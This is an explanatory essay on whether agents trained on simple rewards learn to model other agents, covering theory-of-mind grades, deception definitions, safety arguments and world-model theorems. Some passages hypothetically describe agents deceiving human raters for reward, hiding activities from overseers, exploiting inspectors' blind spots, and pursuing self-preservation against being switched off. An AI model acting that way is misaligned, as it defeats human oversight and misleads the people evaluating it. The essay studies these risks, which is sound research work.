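# Do agents trained on sparse, simple rewards develop rich models of other agents?

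## The question, and what counts as a model of another agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward can be very simple. In a two-player cooking game, each agent might get one point when the pair serves a soup and nothing otherwise. In a competitive game, an agent might get one point for a win.

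Neither rule mentions the other player, but an agent that could tell a skilled partner from a clumsy one, or work out what an opponent wanted, would presumably serve more soups and win more games. Does training on the point alone lead an agent to represent what others can do, want and believe? And can we infer anything from the simplicity of the objective about how well the agent could deceive or manipulate others, including people?

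An agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action, given what the agent observes. An episode is one run of the task, such as one match. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, usually counting later rewards slightly less. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) write this total as R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount just below one (0.99 in their experiments).

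Some policies are reactive, meaning the same view always gives the same odds for each action. Others use a recurrent network, whose memory is a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries from one step to the next. Memory matters because much of what is worth knowing about another agent comes from what it did earlier. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained both kinds of agent in small grid mazes. The reactive agents followed the walls and took whatever they came across, while those with memory explored the interior and sought out the spot they had to visit first to earn the full reward.

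### Sparse, simple and narrow

Three properties of training are easy to confuse. A reward is sparse if it is zero except at rare events. An objective is simple if its rule takes few words to state. Training is narrow if it covers one kind of task, even if the scoring is complicated.

Raileanu and colleagues devised a game whose reward is sparse but hardly simple. Two agents collect coins of three colours on a grid, and each has its own secret colour. Neither gets anything until the game ends after twenty steps. Then both receive the same sum: the square of the number of coins collected in one agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the colour that belongs to neither. In some of the mazes used by Rabinowitz and colleagues, the reward is simple but gives the agent a signal at every step. The agent earned between 0 and 1 for reaching an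 object, lost 0.01 for every move and lost 0.05 for bumping into a wall.

A program that learns only to drive on one simulated motorway has a narrow task, but its reward could be dense and complex, such as a score that updates ten times a second and weighs speed, comfort, lane position and the distance to a dozen other cars. A reward of one point for a win, across thousands of different games, would be sparse and simple, but the training would not be narrow.

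The coin game also shows why the distinction matters. The game's structure means that its agents cannot do well without finding out their partner's colour. They would still need to do this if they received points as each coin was collected, or if the scoring formula were shorter.

### Five grades of richness

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and goals to others and to use those states to predict their behaviour. There is less agreement about what the term should mean for a machine. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticises most earlier work for choosing a technique before defining what it was supposed to achieve.

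As a loose starting definition, an agent has a model of another agent if it holds internal information about the other's abilities, goals, beliefs or policy, and that information changes how it acts. Information that sits unused in the network does not count. In competitive games, such a model is usually called an opponent model. These models can be crude or rich, so a scale with a test at each step is more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

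One experiment with chimpanzees can illustrate the whole scale. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes how Hare and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room that held two pieces of food. One piece lay in the open, and the other lay behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. The dominant takes any food it can see. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than the open one.

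A grade 0 agent has only a fixed reaction to visible behaviour, such as going right when a competitor steps left. Hare and colleagues ruled this out by giving the subordinate a head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant came in. In one condition they also lowered the dominant's door so that the subordinate could not see the dominant at all. The subordinate still preferred the hidden food, but this preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent.

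The same result from a trained agent would deserve more suspicion. The chimpanzees did no better in late trials than in early ones, so they were not learning the behavior during the experiment. An agent that has played a million rounds could have learned to "take the food with an opaque wall on the far side", a rule that doesn't involve the competitor at all. To exclude that rule, an experimenter has to test the agent in a situation the rule doesn't cover. Chimpanzees passed one such test. Animals that had kept out of a human competitor's sight when reaching for food also preferred a silent approach to a noisy one when the human was distracted.

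Grade 1 is tracking a hidden type, meaning a lasting trait such as skill or strategy. Suppose that some competitors always charge and others hang back, but they all look alike. The test is to present an agent with two competitors who are behaving identically now but behaved differently in earlier rounds. An agent at grade 0 treats them the same, whereas one at grade 1 treats them differently because it has retained information from those rounds. That information can be simple and need not concern goals. In their first experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues had a network observe agents that had no goals and moved at random, each with its own fixed odds for each direction. From at most ten past moves, the network predicted the next one about as well as ideal Bayesian statistics allow.

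Knowing a competitor's type lets an agent predict that it will repeat its past behaviour, whereas knowing its goal (grade 2) lets the agent predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. For example, suppose the competitor has twice walked past apples to reach bananas. If someone then moves the bananas across the room and blocks the usual path, an agent that has inferred the goal will expect the competitor to take the new route, even though an agent that has stored a habit would expect the old turn.

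Chimpanzees do something comparable. Tomasello recounts an experiment in which a person failed to hand over food in nine different ways. In three the person was unwilling, and in six the person was trying but unable. The experimenters matched the movements closely across the two groups, yet the chimpanzees grew impatient with the unwilling person and waited for the unable one. The network of Rabinowitz and colleagues made a similar distinction from a single past path. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the network predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had merely taken the nearest object, the prediction was less confident, which was reasonable because a fifth of the agents were heavily penalized for every move and took whatever was close.

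Tracking what a competitor knows is a step toward tracking what it believes. In a later version of the food experiment, subordinate chimpanzees kept away from the food if the dominant had watched it being hidden. If the experimenters then replaced that dominant with one that hadn't seen the hiding, the subordinates went for the food. In a turn-taking game with three buckets, chimpanzees avoided the bucket their rival had seen being filled only when the rival had already had its turn. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that chimpanzees avoid any food a rival has looked at.

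Grade 3 also requires representing a belief that may be false. For example, the dominant might watch the food go behind the left barrier, then have its door shut while the food is moved to the right. An agent that knows only the dominant's goal expects it to head for the food. An agent that also tracks who has seen what can conclude that the dominant is uninformed. Only an agent at grade 3 expects the dominant to go left, where it wrongly believes the food is. Psychologists call the version for children the Sally-Anne test.

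Researchers disagree about whether any ape passes false-belief tests. Apes look toward the spot where a mistaken individual will search, but Tomasello reports that they consistently fail tests that require them to act on another's false belief.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a Sally-Anne test for their network. An agent in a maze saw the object it preferred, then had to walk away from it to another spot, at which point the objects were sometimes swapped. The agent still went back if the swap was out of its view, but not if it could see it. The network, which saw the whole maze, predicted both patterns, even when its training had never included a swap, although its boundary between near and far was blurrier than the agents' own. But the score measured how far the network's prediction shifted when the objects moved, so a network that had learned to give distant squares little weight would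 also have done well.

An agent at grade 4 represents what the other agent believes about it. Suppose the subordinate knows where the food is and the dominant does not. If the dominant knows that the subordinate knows, it can watch and follow, so the subordinate should wait or set off in the wrong direction. The clean test keeps the dominant ignorant of the food's location and varies only whether the dominant saw the subordinate watching the food being hidden. An agent at grade 3 behaves the same in both cases.

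Some chimpanzee behavior looks like this. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access*, some subordinates in the original experiment waited until the dominant had left or turned away, and others seemed to distract it with greeting gestures. These were observations rather than controlled comparisons, and an animal or trained network at grade 0 can acquire the habit of waiting until another agent's back is turned.

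A network won't necessarily reach the grades in order. One trained on a thousand false-belief puzzles but with only one kind of partner might pass at grade 3 and fail at grade 1.

### Models that designers build in

ToMnet, the network in several of these examples, has a model of others because its designers gave it one. One part of the network compresses an agent's past episodes into a short vector describing its character. A second part does the same for the current episode so far. A third uses both vectors to predict the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking, and the squares it will pass through. Training directly corrects errors in these predictions. ToMnet never acts in the maze and receives no reward that depends on what the agents do there.

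Self Other-Modeling, the method of Raileanu and colleagues, puts the model inside an agent that acts. The agent's network takes three inputs: the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network with the roles exchanged and compares the output with the move the other player made. It then adjusts the guess, ten times per step, toward a goal that would have produced that move. In effect, the agent infers the other player's goal from what its own goal would have been if it had made the same move. Psychologists call this idea simulation theory, and Cuzzolin points out that it assumes everyone's mind works in a similar way.

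One of the baselines in that work comes closer to testing what reward alone can do. It had the same kind of network, including the memory, and the same reward, but no built-in way to infer the partner's goal. In the coin game, it earned clearly less than the agent with the built-in model, averaged over five training runs. So knowing about the partner could increase reward, and training on reward alone had not captured all of that gain. The experimenters measured the baseline's behavior but did not examine its hidden state, so we can't tell whether it had learned nothing about its partner or just less than the other agent.

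A built-in model shows what a network can represent when its design or training requires it. Only a model that emerges from reward, without that requirement, can show whether sparse, simple rewards lead agents to develop rich models of others. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They contrast their own approach, which explicitly trains agents on others' beliefs and rewards them for predicting those beliefs, with training agents to solve a task and hoping that they develop a theory of mind in the process.

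Other researchers have tried to get models of other agents to emerge from training. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) proposes starting with the chimpanzees' food competition, because obtaining food is a clear goal that a trainer can reward. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) studies the same ability in agents that act for themselves and see only part of their surroundings. Emergent models are hard to find because no part of the network is labelled as one. Researchers therefore either change the circumstances and watch the agent's behaviour, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read facts about the other agent from the network's hidden state.

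### Deception and manipulation

Either of these words can describe a behaviour's effect or the intention behind it. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines deception by its effect. A sender gives a signal, the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own and acts reasonably on it, and the sender gains or stands to gain. This definition does not require intention, unlike the philosophical accounts the survey compares it with, which require a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also defines deception by its effect, following research into animal behaviour, because nobody has settled how far it is useful to ascribe intentions to language models.

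The word "deception" on its own is best defined by its effect, as behaviour that benefits an agent by causing a false belief or a mistaken response in another. Suppose the subordinate walks toward an empty barrier, the dominant follows, and the subordinate doubles back to the food. That is deception, whether the subordinate planned it or acted from a habit that had worked before. Some poker programs bluff at a fixed, calculated rate, and they deceive in this sense without any model of their opponent.

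Showing that a system intends to deceive requires further evidence. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say it did. A quarter of the time it will trade and then deny it. A single such run will look deceitful, although the system did not choose the denial for its effect. He proposes comparing how often a system denies a trade that took place, which protects its gains, with how often it claims a trade that never happened, which protects nothing. If it favors only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the advantage of misleading shapes its choice. Even then, he adds, the strategy may have come from its training data or its instructions.

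Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish intent from incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward in training. It may never act on the incentive, because it lacks data or capacity or because training settled on another solution. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective, though they concede that there is no agreed way to establish this. One approach they discuss is to change what an action achieves and see whether the behaviour adapts. In the food competition, this would mean blindfolding the dominant competitor. If the subordinate kept feinting even though its competitor could not see, it would be acting out of habit.

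Manipulation is a broader term than deception, and philosophers disagree about it more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as an AI system covertly steering a user toward an objective the user does not know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) challenges the secrecy requirement with nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to miss but still commonly count as manipulation. A definition that covers these cases is influencing someone's choices by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, with deception as one form.

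The European Union's AI Act has a ban on harmful manipulation that can apply whether or not the manipulation is intended. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers certain techniques used with "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where significant harm follows or is reasonably likely.

Researchers who want to measure manipulation have to decide whether to measure the manipulator's behavior, its effect on the target, or both. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both in experiments with 10,101 people. They counted how often a language model used manipulative tactics and separately measured how much people's beliefs and decisions changed. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict the size of those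 changes.

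## Arguments from the simplicity of an objective to the danger of an agent

Researchers arguing from first principles have reached three different answers. Some expect an agent with no reason to think about people to be bad at manipulating them. Others expect almost any goal to give a capable agent a reason to understand and influence whoever is around it. A third group focuses less on the goal and more on who else is around the agent while it learns.

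### Keeping people out of the system

The reassuring argument is that an agent with a simple, impersonal objective should be a poor manipulator, because manipulating someone well takes knowledge of what they want, believe and overlook. According to this argument, training teaches an agent what helps it score. If its objective does not mention people, knowing about them will not help, so it will not learn much about them.

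The weak step is the inference that if an objective does not mention people, knowing about them will not help an agent achieve it. A rule that rewards a robot for each parcel delivered does not mention the receptionist who decides whether to let the robot in, but knowing how the receptionist decides could help the robot deliver more parcels.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue more carefully in *Thoughts on Human Models* that safety researchers should put more work into AI systems without "human models", meaning models of what people prefer or approve of, or of how people think and behave. One of their reasons is that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the plan before building it. A plan that looks good probably is good if the system knows about transport and nothing about the inspectors, but if it also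 knows what they like, it may have tailored the plan to please them.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that of every 100 plans, 20 are good and look good, and 5 are bad but look good by accident. A plan that passes inspection then has an 80% chance of being good. If knowledge of the inspectors raises the number of bad plans that look good from 5 to 60, that chance drops to 25%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material.

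Their other main worry is bugs, which might leave a powerful system pursuing some goal without limit. They would rather that goal were abstract, like solving puzzles, than tied to human preferences, where a flipped sign could set the system against what people value. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide its activities or guess which loopholes its overseers would miss. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that understands people would need only a small change to start using that understanding against them.

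Kumar and Garrabrant focus on how much information about people reaches the system. They expect an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds to be much less likely to form models of people than one trained on human text and video. Their reasons would apply equally to short and long reward rules.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their arguments as decisive. They acknowledge that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who set them, and that it is hard to specify a transit network without reference to passengers. They also grant that it is not obvious how to make good use of a system that knows nothing about people, and that systems that do model people may perform better. Ignorance of people does not completely remove the inspection problem either, because developers who keep adjusting a system until its plans pass are selecting for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant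 think this pressure is weaker than the one inside a system that models its inspectors.

A proposal called STEM AI applies the same idea to training data. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. The training would be narrow whether the reward rule was short or long. The objective might still be dangerous, because a very capable system could have intermediate goals that put it at odds with people. The proposal is meant to protect people by keeping the system from learning about them.

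That protection is incomplete, because a model confined to science problems could design another model that was not confined. The confined model would also be little help with work that involves people, including research on aligning AI with human aims. And an agent can learn about the people who supervise its reasoning during training, so a strict ban on models of humans would rule out a kind of oversight that might make the agent safer.

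### Almost any goal makes people worth understanding

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses that support the opposite conclusion. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. A brilliant agent might want only to calculate more decimal places of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

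The items on that list give an agent a reason to influence people, although influence is not itself on the list. People own the computers that a pi-calculating agent could use, and they can switch the agent off.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about reinforcement learning. They treat other agents as part of the environment, which an agent observes and affects like anything else. An agent that can anticipate and influence others can typically earn more reward. They conclude that maximising reward will produce social intelligence if the agent's environment calls for it.

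Silver and colleagues' main example is an agent that receives one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this well in the real world, the agent may need to understand tides, use vehicles and "persuade people to help collect pebbles". A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has reason to bluff about where it has hidden its nuts. Silver and colleagues also expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities if the environment is complex enough. On that view, we can learn little about an agent's social skills from its reward rule.

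But an agent does not necessarily learn everything that would be useful to it. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments. Carroll and colleagues' distinction between incentive and behaviour also applies, since an agent may have an incentive to persuade people but never discover that doing so would earn it pebbles.

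Bostrom himself says that the value of an ability depends on the agent's goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good and then digests part of its own brain. He also gives the standard formula for the value of a piece of information, which can be written as

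V = (expected result of the best decision with the information) − (expected result of the best decision without it).

In the usual idealised model, the value of information is never negative, and it is zero for information that would never change a decision. An agent whose only goal is to calculate pi would therefore gain nothing from knowing about people who could never affect its work.

*Reward is enough* drew several replies. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called its claim almost too vague to have meaning and complained that Silver and colleagues kept asserting it without specific evidence. This criticism is partly fair, because unless someone says in advance which environments "need" social intelligence, no experiment could contradict the claim that they will produce it. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) also denies that maximising reward explains social intelligence.

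In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents maximise rewards but dispute that a single number can capture everything an intelligent agent has to balance. For example, an agent may want to persuade an ally to do something today without damaging the ally's trust. They think sophisticated social behaviour is more likely to come from agents that track such aims separately.

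This may be good design advice, but a single reward number can reflect some of these conflicts. If the agent scores fewer points next week because it lost an ally, its total reward is lower. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one number might conceivably develop separate internal rewards, but they think building them in is more practical.

They do not find simple rewards reassuring. They think the pebble collector is strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. They also describe software that trades a household's solar power and might earn the most reward by making bluff bids, even though society would not accept them. So both sides of this dispute think a simple reward can favour deception.

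### Other agents set the demand

Researchers in animal behaviour had already suggested that intelligence developed more because of social life than because of practical goals. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes are so much cleverer than their daily lives seem to require. Chimpanzees learn to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying others, which takes little reasoning. The gorillas he watched for two months had plenty of food, few predators and little to do.

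Humphrey argued that apes need their intelligence to deal with each other. Robinson Crusoe's island was full of practical problems, but in Humphrey's reading, the arrival of Man Friday made life really difficult. A social partner reacts, so planning becomes like chess, where each move allows several replies. If animals that outwit their companions also have more offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, an effect Humphrey calls a ratchet.

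Byrne and Whiten later named such ideas "Machiavellian intelligence". *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) describes the challenge as balancing cooperation and competition with diverse individuals. If this also holds for machines, the number and variety of other agents in training should matter more than the wording of the reward.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, apply the argument to machine learning. They imagine a solitaire version of Go in which one player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

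The second player also keeps changing. When White finds a better strategy, Black has to learn new replies, which creates a new problem for White, even if the reward stays the same. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

An autocurriculum doesn't always lead to progress. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the three moves forever, each countering the other. Agents in more complicated games can fall into the same loop if they forget how to beat old strategies, so successful self-play usually trains an agent against many of its earlier versions. Leibo and colleagues suggest that autocurricula may not produce enough variety by themselves.

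An agent can also learn to play better without understanding the other player better. An autocurriculum creates pressure to win, and whether the easiest way to win involves a model of the opponent depends on the game.

### A short rule can require a complex policy

Chess and Go show why the length of a reward rule is a bad guide to what an agent has to learn. AlphaZero, a program that learned both games by self-play, received no reward in Go until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. That rule fits on one line, but playing well is far more complicated, because a policy has to pick a good move in an enormous number of positions, most of which no one has ever seen.

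Silver and colleagues point out that the same method produced different abilities in different games. AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory in Go, and learned about king safety and piece mobility in chess. None of these was part of the reward, so the extra complexity came from the rules of each game and from the opposition.

A simple policy can also satisfy a complicated reward rule. For example, a rule could have fifty clauses, all of which an agent satisfies by standing still. Rule length and policy complexity therefore don't determine each other.

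However, a complex policy need not include a model of other agents. King safety, for example, is a property of the board position. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, an equilibrium strategy gives the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent, so a player who had one could ignore who the opponent was. Knowing that a particular opponent always panicked when attacked might help a player win more often, but only if the guaranteed result left room for improvement. AlphaZero's strength is therefore good evidence that simple rewards can produce sophisticated behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they produce models of other minds.

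### One rule in four settings

Suppose an agent's whole reward rule is "one point when a point is recorded", and it is in an empty maze where stepping on a plate adds a point to an electronic counter. Knowing the route and how the plate works helps it score. Information about other agents would not change its best action, so by the formula above that information has zero value.

A variant of this task adds a partner and a second plate. In each of ten rounds, the counter records a point only if both agents choose the same plate. This partner always goes left. The agent can learn to always go left too, the same way it learned where the walls are. Doing so earns all ten points, so the agent gains nothing by watching the partner during an episode.

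In the next case, the agent meets a new partner each episode, drawn from a large population in which half always go left and half always go right. The partners all look the same. If the agent always goes left, it averages five points. If it guesses in the first round, sees where the partner goes and then goes the same way, it averages half a point from the first round and nine from the rest. Tracking the partner's type therefore adds 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 points per episode.

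This still requires only grade 1 on the earlier scale, and the agent need remember only a single fact. Knowing more would help with more demanding partners. If partners wanted different objects, and someone moved the objects between rounds, it would help to infer the partners' goals. If some partners didn't see the objects being moved, it would also help to track their false beliefs.

Finally, suppose a person replaces the counter in the first maze, watching from a chair and recording a point whenever the agent seems to have reached the plate. Each real visit takes ten steps, but in four steps the agent can reach a spot that the person would mistake for the plate. In 200 steps, real visits earn 20 points and fake ones earn 50. Knowing what the person can see, what convinces them and when their attention wanders now helps the agent earn more points. Language models trained on people's ratings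 are in a similar position.

Even here, the agent might not need a rich model of the person. If the same person always sits in the same chair, the agent could learn by trial and error to stop at the convenient spot without representing the person at all. Stopping there would still be deception, judged by its effect. If hundreds of people took turns, with different views of the maze and different standards, the agent would benefit from working out what each one could see and would accept.

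The reward rule is the same seven words in every setting. The reassuring argument holds for the empty maze but fails in the last setting, even though the rule still doesn't mention a person. The example shows only what would increase the agent's reward. Formal theorems can sometimes establish what a successful agent must represent, but experiments are needed to find out whether a real network learns it.

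### Observations that would separate the arguments

A useful experiment would keep the partners the same and vary only the length of the reward rule. If a short rule offers protection in itself, agents trained on it should know less about their partners than agents trained on a longer rule that rewards the same behaviour. Neither Bostrom's theses nor Humphrey's hypothesis gives any reason to expect that difference.

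Another experiment would keep the reward rule the same and vary the training partners, from a single fixed one to hundreds with different skills and goals. If the other agents determine how rich a model an agent needs, then training with more varied partners should leave more information about partners in the agent's hidden state and make it perform better with partners it has never met. If neither effect appeared, that would count heavily against this view, provided that the differences between partners affected the score.

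Experimenters could also hold both of these constant and train more capable agents. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise what would serve their goals. If he is right, more capable agents should find more ways to influence others, even when training includes few other agents, as long as those few affect the reward. If the variety of other agents in training is what matters, extra capability should add much less.

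The most informative test would be to train a very capable agent without exposure to people or any trace of them, then place it among people who could help or hinder it. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal depends on such an agent being a clumsy manipulator. Bostrom's argument is consistent with the agent being clumsy at first but suggests that it would have strong reasons to improve, so the practical disagreement is about how quickly it would do so.

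Today's language models can't provide that test, because they learn from human text before any reward training. A model that manipulates people skilfully after training on mathematics problems may have had the skill beforehand. Researchers have to compare the model before and after that training to find out what the reward added.

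## Theorems on what a successful agent must represent

Some theorems show that any agent reaching a given level of performance on a set of tasks must have certain information in its choices or memory, whatever its design or training. Such theorems can sometimes rule out the possibility that an agent scored well without knowing about its partner, which it might have done even if that knowledge would have raised its score.

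The best-known early attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the proof establishes much less than the title claims. Under several strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby showed that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. They counted this fixed pattern of responses as a model. But a regulator that ignores its surroundings and takes the same action in every state also has a fixed pattern of responses, so it could count as a model too.

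### Questioning an agent through its choices

Richens and colleagues use a more demanding definition, in which a world model is a set of estimates, with limited error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They write the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ as P_ss′(a), or P for short. Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

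The agent receives a goal and acts accordingly. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of these, or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

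The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The proof uses either-or goals to query the agent. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.6, and a researcher wants to know whether the agent's policy reflects this. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button, then pull the lever 25 times and see the door open at most 10 times. Or it can press a blue button, then pull the lever 25 times and see the door open more than 10 times. The first press commits the agent to one alternative. The agent can't change how often the door opens, so a good agent presses the button for the more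 likely outcome, which here is blue.

The researcher then moves the dividing line to 11 openings, then 12, and so on. A perfect agent still presses blue at 14, because the chance of more than 14 openings is about 59%. At 15 it switches to red, because the chance of at most 15 openings is about 58%. The researcher uses only this switching point to estimate the door's chance of opening as 15/25 = 0.6, without asking the agent for a probability, looking inside it, or counting how often the door opens.

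An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate, P̂, still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Each pull takes two sub-goals, one for the pull and one for its result, and the choice of button adds one more, so 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the estimate would lie between about 0.4 and 0.6.

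The bound tightens as goals get deeper, even for an agent that often fails. With δ = 0.9, goals of depth 451 give the same error bound of 0.105. But the bound allows large relative errors about rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error can be about 0.021, which is twice the probability itself. An agent could satisfy the bound without representing that a usually honest partner cheats once in a hundred rounds.

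Although the theorem does not mention other agents, it can cover some of them. If a partner always reacts to the visible state of the game with the same probabilities, it is effectively part of the environment. The world model then includes facts such as how likely the partner is to step aside when the agent approaches. That is knowledge of how to influence the partner, but not of why the partner steps aside.

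The either-or tasks in the proof involve only one agent finding its way around. Richens and colleagues more boldly suggest that simple goals of this kind could explain how the many abilities that world models support, including social cognition, arose in nature without the social pressures that Humphrey and others emphasise. But a model of an environment with no other agents contains no information about them, so an animal that had learned to predict its surroundings this way would still have to learn about its companions by interacting with them.

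They also tried a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. However, these agents planned with a world model that their designers had built in. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but it doesn't show that training on reward would have produced one.

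### Immediate goals

In a companion theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals for the next step, its choices place no limits on any individual transition probability. For example, if every action in an environment has the same effect, any choice is optimal whether a door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so the agent's choices are compatible with both probabilities.

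If one lever is better than another, such an agent still has to know which is better, but it doesn't have to know by how much.

A goal can be simple without being immediate, since an agent that gets one point at the end of a long game may have to plan many steps ahead.

### Randomness and hidden states

Many agents choose partly at random, and few see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both kinds of agent.

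If an agent randomises, the researcher can note which button it is more likely to press. This requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a fair coin for every either-or goal achieves at least half of what the best agent could, and the researcher learns nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. With P = 0.5, 25 pulls and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

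Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. A goal can offer just two sequences, such as three openings in a row or five failures in a row, instead of covering every possible way to get at most 10 openings in 25 pulls. The agent's preferences between runs of different lengths reveal P.

In the extension to hidden states, the agent's choices would reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looked identical to it, because the goals refer to the true states. There is no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it has pulled the lever 25 times, and it could achieve the goal without ever knowing. The only decision that takes thought is which button to press first, and for that the agent has to know how often the door opens.

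This limits what the theorem implies about partners, whose skills, goals and beliefs are usually hidden. An agent with goals about a partner's true state of mind would need to know how that state changes. But the goals in a game are usually about things the agent can observe, such as soups served. Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if its goals refer only to observations, but does not establish how much it would need to know. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

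### When memory must keep histories apart

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses hidden information in terms of what an agent has to remember. Its results also limit the agent's average failure across tasks rather than its worst failure, so the agent can do badly at a few.

They start from a simple bet. The agent chooses left or right, which succeed with probabilities u_L and u_R. Its normalised regret, δ, is the fraction of the best achievable success rate that it gives up. If it picks the worse option with probability w, then

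δ = w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

When exactly one of the two options will succeed, the probabilities add up to one. If m is the distance of each from ½, the formula becomes

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can choose wrongly. The limit is strict for lopsided bets and very loose for bets close to a coin toss.

Now consider two histories that end with the same view. After one of them, left is clearly the better bet, and after the other, right is. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet the same way in both cases, so it will do badly in at least one. Nayebi proves that its average regret must then be at least

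q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ),

where γ is the minimum distance of the two bets from even odds, and q is how often the agent's memory merges two such histories and it faces such a bet. An agent with lower regret must have a memory that keeps the histories apart.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that collect rewards over many steps under hidden conditions. Suppose two conditions require different actions at a place the agent has to pass through. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both conditions, its memory at that place must differ between them.

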